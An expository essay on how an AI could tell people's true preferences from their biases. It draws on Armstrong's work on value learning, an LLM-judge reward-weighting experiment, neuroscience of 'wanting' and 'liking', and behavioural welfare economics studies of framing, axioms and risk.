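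Steiner also suspected that the short questions conceal most of the difficulty. An AI has to extract both a person's answer and the mental model behind it, and doing so may already require the theory of mind that the plan is meant to provide. Steiner distrusted using preferences about preferences, because people often endorse general principles that would be disastrous if an AI carried them out.

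A commenter answered that all machine learning has to generalise from examples, so researchers will need to solve that problem anyway. The AI could find every reasonable generalisation of what people have told it, invent cases where these generalisations give different answers, and ask people about those cases. Steiner replied that better algorithms would not be enough. A program that has learned to write the numbers from 0 to 20 in binary may fail at 33 unless its designers built it to go beyond its examples. Someone has to choose the right generalisation of human values, and people are least reliable about the strange cases where the generalisations differ.

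### How far a few labels would reach

In 2020 Armstrong described an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario for teaching an AI with labelled examples. In the optimistic one, developers label a few cases, such as one instance of anchoring, and add a few general statements, such as "people are at least weakly rational". The AI then forms its own categories of preference, belief and bias that match the human ones.

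In the pessimistic scenario, the human categories do not correspond to any natural grouping. Anchoring, hindsight bias, the illusion of control and racial bias have little in common with one another, and some biases resemble preferences more than they resemble other biases. For example, a landlord's dislike of tenants of another race is as steady as a taste in food. An AI that had learned about bias from anchoring might well classify that dislike as a preference.

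Armstrong developed this worry in *What are biases, anyway* (2021). Biases vary in form much more than preferences, which are nearly always either a ranking of options or a number for each option. The planning fallacy is a false belief, hyperbolic discounting is a way of weighing delays, and anchoring is the influence of an irrelevant number, so labelling one of them as a bias is little help in identifying the others. Definitions can also be circular. Some writers define a person's true preferences as whatever remains after removing their biases, so they can't then define a bias as a departure from those preferences.

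A commenter on the two scenarios suggested reducing the number of labels by comparing what people do with what they approve of. For example, people's actual choices are more impatient than the choices they endorse. If their preferences are the same in both cases, the difference must come from biases. This could work for someone like Alice, who means to go to the café and ends up in the doughnut shop. It would not work for the student, whose false belief would lead him or her to approve a two-week plan as readily as make one.

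Armstrong's later work deals with what happens when an AI applies a concept to a case that its examples did not cover. In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, he describes an AI that learns from pictures in which every smiling face has the word "happy" written on it and every unsmiling face has the word "sad". If the AI gets a reward for "happy" pictures, the reward could refer to the face or the word, and the pictures don't show which. Once the AI can edit the words, it can produce unsmiling faces marked "happy". Armstrong calls this model splintering. He and his colleagues published a benchmark that tests whether an AI detects that the face and the word no longer match and produces several possible meanings for its reward.

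The concept of a bias can splinter in the same way. In a set of labelled examples, the biased choice may always break a textbook rule and also be one the person later regrets. But if a customer pays more for chocolates because the seller was polite, and is glad to have done so, the choice meets only the first of these conditions.

Armstrong says no theory shows that concepts can always be extended safely, or that the attempt must fail. Some old concepts have more than one successor, as when the everyday idea of temperature led both to a quantity in physics and to the study of how warm people feel. Others have had more or less a single line of development, as when "all men are created equal" eventually led to votes for women. Armstrong thinks experiments are the way to find out whether human values can be extended safely. He strongly believes, but has not proved, that an AI trained on videos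 of happy people would find "real people being happy" among the simpler explanations of its reward, just behind "videos of happy people".

### Taking psychology as roughly true

Armstrong argued that preferences and biases contain more information than behaviour, but he also suggested a short cut. Developers could give a collection of psychology research to an AI that understands human concepts and tell it to take the research as roughly true. A commenter pointed out that Armstrong himself understood human concepts, and asked whether he thought he could extract the right assumptions this way.

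Researchers do not always agree about what counts as an error, even for anchoring, Armstrong's clearest case. Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues argue in *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources* that starting from a number and adjusting it can be a sensible way to save mental effort. People may still not want irrelevant numbers to affect what they pay. But an AI that took the title literally might stop treating anchored prices as mistakes, even though an assistant with effort to spare could help people correct them.

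Horter and colleagues came close to testing the suggestion in 2026. They asked language models, whose training text covers a great deal of psychology, to judge how biased each human choice looked, and then gave the suspicious choices less weight. Their main source of questions was the dataset in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2025), which has 30,000 test cases covering 30 biases. They excluded stereotyping, which they classed as a social bias, and kept the other 29. For each question they paired a biased answer with an unbiased one, and simulated annotators who chose the biased answer three times out of four.

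The judge gave each choice a score, D, from 0 to 1, for the probability that it reflected a bias. The rationality parameter for that choice was then

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

where θ is the score at which β falls to a half and k sets how abruptly it falls. For this dataset, θ was 0.40 and k was 30. A choice with a score of 0.3 therefore gets a β of 0.95, and one with a score of 0.5 gets 0.05.

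If three recorded choices are biased and one is unbiased, a reward model trained with any fixed β rates the biased answer higher, but a variable β can reverse the result. For example, if the biased choices each score 0.5 and the unbiased one scores 0.3, the unbiased choice has nearly seven times the combined influence of the three biased ones at the start of training.

Horter and colleagues used the reward model to train a small language model, Mistral-7B, and measured how often it gave the unbiased answer afterwards. Before training, it had given that answer 42.4 per cent of the time.

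| Unbiased to biased choices in training | Fixed β of 1 | β set by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 1 to 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 1 to 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Other fixed values of β and random values did about as badly at a ratio of three to one. A second small model, Qwen3-8B, improved from 45.8 to 60.0 per cent with the variable β.

Results varied widely between biases around the average of 67.6 per cent. The judge was right more than 85 per cent of the time on 21 of the biases, and accuracy on each of these was more than 80 percentage points higher than with the fixed β. On four biases the judge did little better than guessing, and the gain was at most one percentage point. Across all the biases, the rank correlation between the judge's accuracy and the improvement was 0.84.

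Results also depended on what the judge scored. On a smaller set of questions, a version that scored the answer got 54.6 per cent right, while one that scored only how likely the question was to provoke a bias got 9.4 per cent. Because the second version doesn't score the answer, it gives a statistician who solves the Linda problem as little weight as everyone who gets it wrong.

The judge's results depended on labelled examples as well as its training text. For some biases, it could tell the two kinds of answer apart but consistently picked the unbiased answer as the biased one. This is a practical version of the problem with the negated explanation of the student. The researchers fixed it by using 20 labelled examples of each bias, about 580 in all, to find these cases and reverse the scores. They also used known answers to choose k and θ.

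#### What the experiment leaves open

No human annotators took part, and real people's errors would not come in such tidy pairs. The method also needs some unbiased choices to amplify.

The meaning of "accuracy" also limits what the results can show. Logic or statistics can settle many of the 205 questions in the smaller set, such as the Linda problem. A more powerful judge, ChatGPT 5.2, identified the biased answer in 98 per cent of that set's pairs, but the trained model gave the unbiased answer only 49.2 per cent of the time. With just 21 test questions, its lead over the untrained model was not statistically significant. For the larger dataset, the researchers counted as correct whichever option the dataset's own measure rated least biased, so a high score means that the model's answers match the judgement of the people who designed the measure. Neither set tests a dispute like the one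 about the polite chocolate seller, where the question is what somebody values.

Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism in letting a language model decide that people did not mean what they chose. They respond that they reinterpret choices only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. This amounts to Armstrong's suggestion that an AI should take the research as roughly true. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* questions that starting point, because many mental short cuts serve people well and choosing which ones a language model should keep is itself an ethical decision. The paper considers keeping those that work well in practice, but to apply that test, somebody would first have to say what people want the short cuts to achieve.

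### When the judge has biases of its own

A language model that judges human errors may make similar errors itself. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave the same 22 dilemmas to several models and a representative sample of 285 Americans. The models were more altruistic than the people when self-interest conflicted with the common good. In moral dilemmas, they showed a stronger omission bias than the people did, usually preferring to do nothing even when acting would have better results.

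A second study, with 490 people, found the same omission bias. It also found that all the models except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", a bias that the human participants did not have. Rewording a question could therefore change these models' advice even when the action stayed the same. 404 Media reported that Cheung and colleagues think companies may have introduced this bias when they fine-tuned the models to behave well. If so, training on human judgements of good behaviour produced an error that the humans did not make.

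Later research found a similar pattern in medicine. Petrova (2025), in *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning*, describes a study in *NEJM AI* in which language models made biased clinical recommendations, often with larger biases than practising doctors. The size of such effects can depend on how researchers present the question. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral verdicts could change when the options were labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". They concluded that earlier findings about what models value did not hold up.

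A judge that shares a bias with the annotators will tend to give their biased choices low bias scores, so those choices will keep nearly their full weight in training. Developers could correct this with labelled examples if they agreed on the labels. They probably would agree about the habit of answering "no", since hardly anyone thinks the wording of a question should decide whether an act is right. Omission bias is harder to label, because many people believe that causing harm is worse than allowing it. Whether an AI should discount their choices depends on whether that belief is a mistake or one of their values, and anyone who calls it "omission bias" has already assumed that it is a mistake.

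## Looking inside the person for preferences

The impossibility theorem limits what an AI can conclude from behaviour, but behaviour has causes inside the person. Two students may put off the same paper for different reasons, in which case something in their brains must differ too. An AI that could follow one student's thinking might find that the student wants to finish on time but misjudges how long the paper will take.

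### Alice's poker hand

Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with Texas Hold'em, a form of poker in which players combine their own two cards with five shared ones. The shared cards are the seven of hearts, the tens of clubs and spades, the queen of clubs and the king of diamonds. Alice holds two more kings, which gives her three kings and two tens. Her opponent, Bob, can beat this only if he holds the other two tens. The chance of a random hand containing both is 1 in 990, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice can call, in which case the better hand takes the money, or fold and lose only what she has already bet.

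Alice calls. She may want the money and think the odds are in her favour. Or she may want Bob, believe from his manner that he has the tens, and hope to flatter him by letting him win big. In this situation the two reward functions are exact opposites, and her action fits both. But suppose an observer could see which of two algorithms her brain was following:

| | How it estimates Alice's chance of winning | When it calls |
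|---|---|---|
| Money algorithm | From her cards and the shared cards | If the chance is above 0.5 |
| Love algorithm | From Bob's behaviour | If the chance is below 0.5 |

Both algorithms call with these cards against this opponent. Someone who could read the steps of Alice's algorithm would still know what she wanted, because one algorithm calls when she expects to win and the other calls when she expects to lose.

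In practice, we could find out what a human Alice wanted by watching her play other hands, such as one in which she knew Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this but point out that anyone who judges another person this way is already making a huge number of normative assumptions.

### What the variables mean

The algorithms reveal Alice's wishes only if "chance of winning" means what it seems to, and brains contain no such labels. In *Figuring out what Alice wants part II*, Armstrong asks how an observer could know what the number based on Bob's behaviour stands for. Alice might think Bob bluffs by looking confident when his cards are bad. The love algorithm produces a low number when Bob looks confident, so for this Alice a low number would mean that Bob's hand is weak. She would be calling to win, and the same steps would show that she wanted money.

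Armstrong thinks an observer can often rule out such readings by checking how a part of the algorithm connects to the rest. If a number rises whenever Alice's cards improve relative to a random hand, it almost certainly measures her hand. The label on the number based on Bob's behaviour would be accurate if the number also depended on her cards, or if Alice corrected it in the right direction whenever Bob showed his cards.

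The same check can distinguish a false belief from an unexpected wish. Armstrong imagines Alice playing Codenames, a game in which Bob gives a clue and she has to guess which word on the table he means. Bob says "aquatic", meaning "dolphin", and Alice picks "New York". She relies on a mental map of Bob's word associations, which is wrong and gets worse every round. Considered alone, the map looks like a way to lose on purpose. But if it belongs to a larger model that Alice uses whenever she sees or thinks about Bob, Armstrong would say that she is trying to understand him and failing. The student's two-week estimate might pass the check too. If the student also relied on it when promising friends a free weekend, it would be hard to interpret as anything but a belief.

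### Three levels of access

Armstrong later generalised the example, using an idea of Gorman's, by describing three levels of access to an agent:

- Black-box access allows an observer to put the agent in any situation and see what it does. Complete access of this kind reveals the policy.
- White-box access also shows the algorithm, including which parts pass information to which, but without labels.
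- Structured white-box access adds the correct labels, such as "beliefs", "preferences" and "action selector".

An observer with black-box access to Alice sees that she calls, and one with white-box access sees her brain compare a number with 0.5. The observer needs structured white-box access to see that the number is her estimated chance of winning. Armstrong thinks people have a mixture of black-box and structured white-box access to one another. When they see someone freeze on a stage, they use their own understanding of minds to label the reaction "fear".

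Armstrong accepts that a preference for simplicity helps an observer get from the black box to the white box, because it eliminates useless parts. It helps much less with labelling the parts that remain. An observer could swap the labels "beliefs" and "preferences" and keep every connection between the parts, or shrink both to wires that pass information along and label everything else "action selector". The second labelling is simpler than a sensible one, because it needs no boundaries between the three parts, and it amounts to the indifferent planner.

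To exclude such labellings, Armstrong would add assumptions about how the labelled parts behave. For example, preferences usually change more slowly than beliefs, so a part that changes completely after one observation probably contains beliefs.

A commenter, like Kokotajlo, thought that the simplest account might separate aims from methods anyway. For example, when hockey teams change ends for the second period, only the aims need to change in an account that stores them separately. Armstrong doubted that this would isolate preferences, but agreed that the question was worth investigating empirically.

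#### Whether there is a component to find

Another commenter doubted that preferences are a part of the agent at all. The agent might contain only parameters a, b, c, d and so on, from which an observer calculates

preferences = f(a, b, c, d, …)

The function f would then exist only in the observer's head. In the same way, a town has an average income even if no household earns it.

Armstrong agreed that preferences are a way of interpreting a robot or a person, as he says of the preference stance. A robot's programmer could label its variables, but somebody else might find other labels clearer or more useful. He thought preferences might still turn out to be a natural category once people put some effort into defining them.

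If the commenter is right, examining the brain would still help, because two people with the same policy can have different values of a, b, c and d. But somebody would have to choose f, and the preferences attributed to a person could depend on that choice.

### "Wanting" and "liking"

Neuroscientists have found more than one brain process that looks like a preference. In their review *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Robinson and Berridge (2024) recall that most researchers in the 1980s believed the brain chemical dopamine produced pleasure. Berridge tested this on rats, which, much like human infants, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones.

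In one experiment, researchers destroyed 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in two regions of rats' brains, the nucleus accumbens and the dorsal striatum. The rats never ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord. Yet when the researchers put a sweet solution into the rats' mouths, the rats showed the normal signs of pleasure. Stimulating the dopamine system made other rats pursue food more, but they showed no more pleasure in eating it.

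Berridge calls the urge that depends on dopamine "wanting" and the pleasure reaction "liking". The quotation marks distinguish these processes, which can be unconscious, from conscious feelings. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018) reports that "liking" depends on a network of small "hotspots", each about a cubic millimetre in a rat. Injecting opioids or some other chemicals there can double or triple the signs of pleasure, but injecting dopamine cannot.

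"Wanting" can also depart from what an animal has learned, and change before the animal has any experience to justify the change. In another experiment, a lever appeared in the wall just before rats received a mouthful of water as salty as the Dead Sea, and the rats learned to shrink from the lever. Researchers then used drugs to deplete the rats' sodium, a condition the animals had never experienced. When the lever next appeared, the rats jumped on it and nibbled it, although they had not tasted the salt again and had only ever found it disgusting. This does not show that they "wanted" something they would dislike, because sodium depletion also increases "liking" for salt, according to *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009).

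There is similar evidence from people. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who have too little dopamine, rate milkshakes as highly as anyone else, even if they are apathetic about getting them. In a study that Robinson and Berridge describe, cocaine users could press one button for a dose of cocaine too low to feel and another for salt water. They said both buttons were worthless, and often insisted they had pressed them equally, but they had pressed the cocaine button more.

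#### Which of them is the preference

Berridge also distinguishes "wanting" from cognitive wanting, the ordinary desire for a goal, which depends on memories and expectations. The three usually coincide, but addiction can separate them. Someone may feel a strong urge to take a drug, expect little pleasure from it and sincerely desire to quit.

An AI that treated "wanting" as the preference would supply the drug and count the desire to quit as an error. If it used cognitive wanting instead, it would count the relapse as the error. An AI that used "liking" would look for whatever gave the person the most pleasure, even if they never sought it, just as the rats enjoyed sugar but would not go and get it. Brain research can distinguish the three processes better than behaviour alone can, but it doesn't show which one an AI should serve.

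Even the label "liking" depends on an assumption about what a facial expression means. Researchers treat lip-licking as a sign of pleasure in rats for much the same reason that parents do in infants. The assumption is plausible and the drug experiments fit it well, but it is still an interpretation of behaviour.

Some researchers also dispute the division between "wanting" and "liking". In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025), Edmund Rolls calls the dissociation only "apparent". His theory is that genes specify a goal, and that this one specification accounts for both the effort to reach it and the pleasure of getting it. Others accept the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction for stimulants but argue that opioid addiction does not require the dopamine system. Robinson and Berridge (2026) reply in *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of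 addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?* that their theory covers opioids too, and acknowledge that this is controversial.

### Whether values and biases have separate origins

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022) that the genome cannot directly build a separate circuit for most human values and biases. If people were born with such circuits, researchers might be able to find them and sort the values from the biases.

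Turner compares the genome to a developer who wants an AI to value trees. Before training, the developer cannot write a program that counts the trees the AI believes exist, because nobody knows which part of the network will represent trees. The same problem arises for the genome with a concept such as death. A person learns the concept, probably in the cortex, and it can end up in different places in different brains. Genes therefore cannot specify a circuit that detects thoughts of death and responds with fear. But they can connect circuits to the nerve cells of the eye, whose position is predictable, so an inborn detector for cute faces is possible.

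Turner applies this to values, such as caring about one's family, and to biases, such as framing effects and the sunk cost fallacy (continuing something because of what one has already spent on it). On this account, both develop as the brain learns from experience, starting from fairly simple inborn circuitry that includes reward signals and learning rules.

A commenter gave the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length look unequal, as an example of a learned error that many people assume is innate. A study published in 1966 compared people from 16 societies. American undergraduates needed one line to be about a fifth longer before the two looked equal, while San foragers in the Kalahari were not fooled.

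If Turner is right, nobody can separate preferences from biases by counting whatever the genes specify as preferences and everything else as error. Researchers also shouldn't expect to find an inborn sunk-cost circuit that they could subtract from the rest of the brain. But a common origin does not make preferences and biases inseparable. Children learn correct and incorrect spellings by the same process, and we can still tell them apart with a dictionary, which supplies a standard that the learning process does not. Separate origins would not be enough to distinguish preferences from biases either. Someone trying to eat less sugar may see their taste for it as a problem even if it is inborn.

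#### Objections to Turner's argument

Several commenters thought the genome can get around the difficulty. One pointed to imprinting, in which a simple inborn circuit makes a chick follow any large moving thing nearby. This is normally a parent, which the chick then learns to recognise in detail. Turner replied that imprinting depends on things an animal can directly see or hear, and could not think of a comparable signal for an idea such as being cheated.

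Another commenter noted that animals had complex systems for regulating their bodies long before they had a cortex. When a person thinks about a dangerous stranger with a weapon, these older systems react, so the genome may influence abstract thoughts through the body. Turner agreed that the essay should have discussed this, but asked for evidence that these systems give the genome access to abstract concepts.

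The genome might also identify a concept by examples. To identify the concept of a tree, it could store the equivalent of a few compressed pictures of trees and find the brain cells that respond to them most. Turner considered this possible but unlikely, and at first put the chance that the genome has access to several interesting kinds of thought below 4 per cent. In October 2024, Turner raised the estimate to 30 per cent after researchers developed gradient routing, a way of steering what a neural network learns into chosen parts of it. The genome might do something similar.

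Critics have also cited twin studies, which suggest that genes explain part of the variation in people's biases. Turner answers that genes can affect a trait without specifying it. Mathematical skill also appears to be heritable, but Turner doubts that the genome contains any mathematics. Genes might instead affect how well certain brain regions learn.

One commenter objected that framing effects and the sunk cost fallacy might result from the brain's limited computing power, while some values might come from rough inborn signals. If so, biases and preferences would have different causes, and researchers could try to separate them by looking for that difference in the brain. Turner replied that limited computing power could explain almost any error, so it does not predict these particular ones. Another participant expected that the way people learn would explain these errors, but did not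 say how.

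## Telling mistakes from preferences in economics and philosophy

When a government enrols workers in a pension automatically, some of those who stay in would not have joined by themselves. Either they wanted to save but never got round to it, or they would rather have had the money now. Behavioural welfare economists try to judge what is good for people whose choices shift in this way. Philosophers face a similar problem. Many of them think a person's good consists in getting what they want, but people want some things only because they are misinformed.

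### Setting aside choices made in misleading conditions

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, rank options by what people choose, without trying to find the true preferences behind those choices. They think choices deserve respect in themselves. They call one option unambiguously better than another if the person never takes the second when the first is available. If the person sometimes takes one and sometimes the other, neither counts as unambiguously better.

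Armstrong's bidder, for example, offers £2 for milk chocolate after hearing a low number and £4 after hearing a high one. At £1.50 the bidder buys the bar either way, so buying is unambiguously better. At £5 the bidder refuses either way. At £3 the choice depends on the number, and Bernheim and Rangel accept that the bidder's choices do not establish whether buying is better. This range of unresolved prices is narrower when the number has less effect on the bids.

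This method never ranks options in a circle, even if the person does. Suppose someone takes apples over pears, pears over plums and plums over apples. Offered all three, they have to take something. If they take the apple, they have passed up a plum for it, so the method no longer ranks plums as unambiguously better than apples.

The range without a verdict is often too wide to be useful. Bernheim and Rangel then allow an observer to discard choices made by someone who misunderstood the options, perhaps by overlooking one, forgetting a relevant fact or predicting the consequences wrongly. American visitors to Britain, for instance, step in front of cars because they look left for traffic that comes from the right. This doesn't show that they want to be run over. What they do once they notice which way the traffic is coming is a better guide to their preferences.

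On this account, a mistake is a choice made in such conditions that conflicts with what the person chooses in better ones. The error is in how the person understands the options, not in how they choose given that understanding. Bernheim and Rangel would use evidence from psychology and neuroscience to identify the bad conditions. They argue, for example, that drug use damages the brain's system for forecasting rewards, which then malfunctions when the user sees things associated with the drug. They would therefore disregard choices made around such cues and look at the commitments the person makes at other times.

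The student's two-week plan would also be suspect, since it rests on a wrong forecast. To replace it, an observer would need a choice the student made with an accurate forecast, and there may not be one. The observer also has to decide what counts as a condition of choice and what counts as part of the option. If the observer describes the bidder as buying "chocolate at a price close to a number just heard", the two bids are for different goods and do not conflict. Bernheim and Rangel say this description would defy common sense. That judgement is a normative assumption, though few people would reject it.

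### People whom the framing does not sway

Researchers usually see each person choose only once, so they cannot tell whose choice would have changed if the options had been presented differently. Goldin and Reck (2018) show in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* that researchers can still learn something about the group. Their example is an internet company that wants to use its customers' data for advertising. If customers have to opt in, 40 per cent let the company use their data, and if they have to opt out, 65 per cent do.

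Suppose the company assigns customers to the two policies at random, and nobody goes against the default just because it is the default. Then the 40 per cent who opt in would also have stayed in, and the 35 per cent who opt out would never have opted in. The other 25 per cent go along with whatever the company has set:

| Customers out of 100 | If they have to opt in | If they have to opt out |
|---|---|---|
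| 40 | Share | Share |
| 35 | Do not share | Do not share |
| 25 | Do not share | Share |

Goldin and Reck assume that people who would choose the same way under both policies want what they choose. There are 75 such people, and 40 of them (53 per cent) prefer to share. The preferences of the other 25 are unknown, so anywhere from 40 to 65 per cent of all customers could prefer sharing.

One way to narrow this range is to change how carefully people decide without changing what they want, for example by simplifying the settings page. Suppose 45 per cent now opt in under the first policy and 50 per cent stay in under the second. Only 5 customers in 100 still follow the default. Of the 20 who have stopped following it, 5 share their data and 15 do not. So at most half of all customers prefer sharing, although a majority of those who were consistent at the start did, because the customers swayed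 by the default were less likely to prefer it.

Without the assumption that nobody defies the default, the data can be very misleading. Suppose 45 customers in 100 follow the default, 40 do the opposite of it and 15 never share. Then 40 per cent share when they have to opt in and 45 per cent when they have to opt out, so most people refuse under either policy. Yet if everyone whose choice depends on the default actually prefers to share, 85 per cent prefer sharing.

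Goldin and Reck applied the method to a large American health care and insurance firm that began enrolling new employees in its pension plan automatically in 1998. Participation was 49 per cent before the change and 86 per cent after it. About 63 per cent of employees were therefore consistent, and 78 per cent of those wanted to join. Goldin and Reck needed further assumptions to estimate more precisely what the others wanted. If employees who followed the default wanted the same as consistent colleagues of the same income, age, sex and race, then 75 per cent of the workforce wanted to join. If they followed the default because the decision mattered little to them, the figure was 69 per cent. Employees likely to leave within two years were more inclined to stay out. Since the firm's contributions became theirs only after two years, staying out may have been sensible for them.

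The method finds only the errors that a change of framing reveals. A student who sets aside two weeks for a paper, whether the calendar suggests two weeks or four, is consistent, so Goldin and Reck's assumption implies that the student wants the two-week plan, even if it is a mistake. Goldin and Reck point out that the assumption fails for anyone who makes the same mistake under every framing.

### Asking people whether they made a mistake

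People can also judge their own choices. The statistician Leonard Savage did so in the 1950s after failing a test of the theory of rational choice that Savage had helped to develop. The test, which Maurice Allais devised, has two parts:

| | Option 1 | Option 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | $1 million for certain | 10% chance of $5 million, 89% chance of $1 million, 1% chance of nothing |
| Second choice | 11% chance of $1 million | 10% chance of $5 million |

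Many people take option 1 the first time and option 2 the second. In the first choice, both options include an 89 per cent chance of $1 million. Replacing this with an 89 per cent chance of nothing turns the first choice into the second. Under the independence axiom in Savage's theory, a part common to both options should make no difference, so a rational person would pick the same option both times. Savage decided that his original answer had been an error and changed it. Allais thought there was nothing irrational about putting a special value on certainty.

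Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked whether other people react as Savage did. Their 110 subjects, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, first read abstract rules and said whether they would like each one to make a choice for them. Six of the rules were standard axioms, such as independence and transitivity (if you choose A over B and B over C, you choose A over C). About 85 per cent of subjects accepted each axiom. To check that subjects were not just agreeing with everything, the researchers also included the opposite of each axiom, which only about 10 per cent accepted.

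The subjects then chose between lotteries that earlier researchers had used to catch people breaking the axioms. A subject might pick a 20 per cent chance of $10 when the alternatives were a 40 per cent chance of $6 and a 20 per cent chance of $7, but switch to the chance of $6 when the chance of $7 was removed. This breaks the axiom of independence of irrelevant alternatives. Nobody would choose a 20 per cent chance of $7 over the same chance of $10, so removing the $7 lottery should not change which of the other two the subject picks. Subjects who had accepted an axiom broke it 30 per cent of the time, and those who had not accepted it broke it 24 per cent of the time, a difference that could be due to chance.

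Finally, the researchers showed the subjects each conflict between an axiom they had accepted and the lotteries they had picked, and let them change either or leave both alone. The subjects changed their lottery choices to fit the axiom in 47 per cent of cases, gave up the axiom in 13 per cent, and left the conflict as it was in 37 per cent.

By this test, the subjects considered nearly half of their violations to be mistakes, but the share differed between axioms. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data and ran a new experiment on irrelevant alternatives with 451 people. They found good evidence that people see violations of irrelevant alternatives and transitivity as mistakes, but not for the other four axioms, which include independence.

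This does not mean that people stand by the other violations. One of the four axioms requires only that people choose the lottery that gives them a better chance of winning more than any given amount. It is hard to imagine anybody rejecting this on principle. It was the most popular axiom in the original study, yet 85 per cent of those who accepted it broke it at least once. Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may fail to recognise violations of the more complicated axioms even when somebody points them out.

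But people do defend their violations of independence. In 1974 the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave people problems like Allais's, along with written arguments for and against the axiom. Many who had violated it read the argument in its favour and kept their answers. Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects, by contrast, accepted the axiom in the abstract, before they knew which of their choices would violate it. An AI that relied on people's own verdicts could therefore get different answers depending on whether it asked first about the axiom or about specific choices, and on whether it presented both sides. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) notes that if people break the axioms deliberately, the theory may be at fault.

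People's standards may also depend on who they are. In a shorter online experiment by Nielsen and Rehbeck, subjects who did worse on a test of careful thinking were more likely to change their choices to fit the axiom. They may have learned more from having the conflict pointed out, or been more willing to defer to a rule. People elsewhere may disagree with undergraduates in Ohio about what counts as a mistake, just as Americans and Indians have explained the same behaviour differently.

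### Attitudes to risk without any risk

A person who dislikes risk and a person who is confused by lotteries may make the same choices. According to prospect theory, the best-known description of how people choose between gambles, people give too much weight to small probabilities and mind losses more than they enjoy equal gains. Economists have often read these patterns as attitudes to risk. If they are right, an assistant that invests somebody's savings should respect those attitudes.

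Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, tested this by taking away the risk. Subjects put a value on lotteries, such as a 10 per cent chance of $25, and on what Oprea calls mirrors. The research blog Data Colada explains that the mirror of this lottery pays 10 per cent of $25, which is $2.50 for certain, but describes the payment in a complicated way. Attitudes to risk can't affect what a certain $2.50 is worth. Yet people valued the mirrors almost exactly as they valued the lotteries, as if they were overweighting small probabilities and avoiding losses, even though the mirrors involved no probabilities and no chance of losing. Subjects who showed these patterns more strongly with mirrors also showed them more strongly with lotteries. Oprea concluded that much of what looks like a taste for or against risk comes from the difficulty of working out what complicated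 options are worth.

Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity Comment*, think the subjects misunderstood the experiment, because 75 per cent made at least one error on the comprehension questions. These subjects also picked plainly inferior options five to ten times as often as people in earlier studies. In the remaining quarter, the typical subject's valuations of the mirrors did not show the pattern that prospect theory predicts.

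In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) answered that this depends on using the median. Among the same careful subjects, the pattern is still there in the mean. For example, if three people value the $2.50 mirror at $2.50 and two value it at $5, the median is $2.50, which is correct, but the mean is $3.50. In *Reply to Data Colada*, Oprea also denied having rejected prospect theory, on the grounds that the theory describes what people do and economists have never quite agreed on why they do it.

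Neither average is enough for an AI that acts for one person at a time. If most people can value a mirror correctly and some cannot, the same cautious choice between lotteries may be a preference in one client and a miscalculation in another. Testing a client with mirrors could help the AI find out which it is, because undervaluing a certain payment is an error that has nothing to do with risk. But a client who values the mirrors correctly may still misjudge real risks in other ways.

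### Whether there is a stable preference underneath

All these methods are easier to defend if people have a settled preference that a mistake can depart from. One reason to doubt that they do is that what people seem to want depends on how a researcher asks. When they choose between a safe and a risky lottery, they tend to pick the safe one, but when they put a price on each, they often price the risky one higher. Many psychologists have concluded that people have no fixed preference in such cases and form one in response to the question.

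O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, show that random error could produce the same results. Suppose 60 people in 100 prefer the safe lottery and 40 the risky one, and everyone's answers are right more often than not. The two kinds of question may still produce different amounts of error:

| | Choose the safe lottery | Price the safe lottery higher |
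|---|---|---|
| 60 people who prefer the safe lottery | 90% of them | 55% of them |
| 40 people who prefer the risky lottery | 40% of them | 10% of them |
| All 100 people | 70 | 37 |

The majority choice switches, although nobody's preference has changed. When the researchers compared their model with hundreds of experiments, 80 to 90 per cent had results compatible with stable preferences.

That test is lenient because many combinations of results would pass it. O'Donoghue and colleagues ran a stricter test, using data in which the same people had both chosen and set prices, and making stronger assumptions about the errors. They rejected stable preferences in about 80 per cent of 84 groups of results. People were more cautious when choosing in about half of the groups and when setting prices in the other half, so there was no single bias to correct for. The researchers add that a rejection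 may mean their assumptions about error were wrong. Noise can explain more of the inconsistency than psychologists used to think, but probably not all of it.

Anchoring provides a stronger reason for doubt. In the experiment by Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec, digits from people's social security numbers affected what they would pay. Once people had an anchor, they behaved consistently, paying more for the better of two wines, for instance, but a different anchor would have moved all their prices together. An observer who saw only the consistency would credit them with stable preferences. Ariely and colleagues called this pattern coherent arbitrariness and saw it as a strong objection to inferring preferences from choices at all.

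In the chocolate auction, however, anchoring moves the prices by £2 but leaves milk £1 ahead of dark. Bernheim and Rangel would let an adviser rely on this ranking of the bars but treat the price as undetermined within a range. An AI shopping for such a person could safely choose between the bars, but it could not say that £3 was too much.

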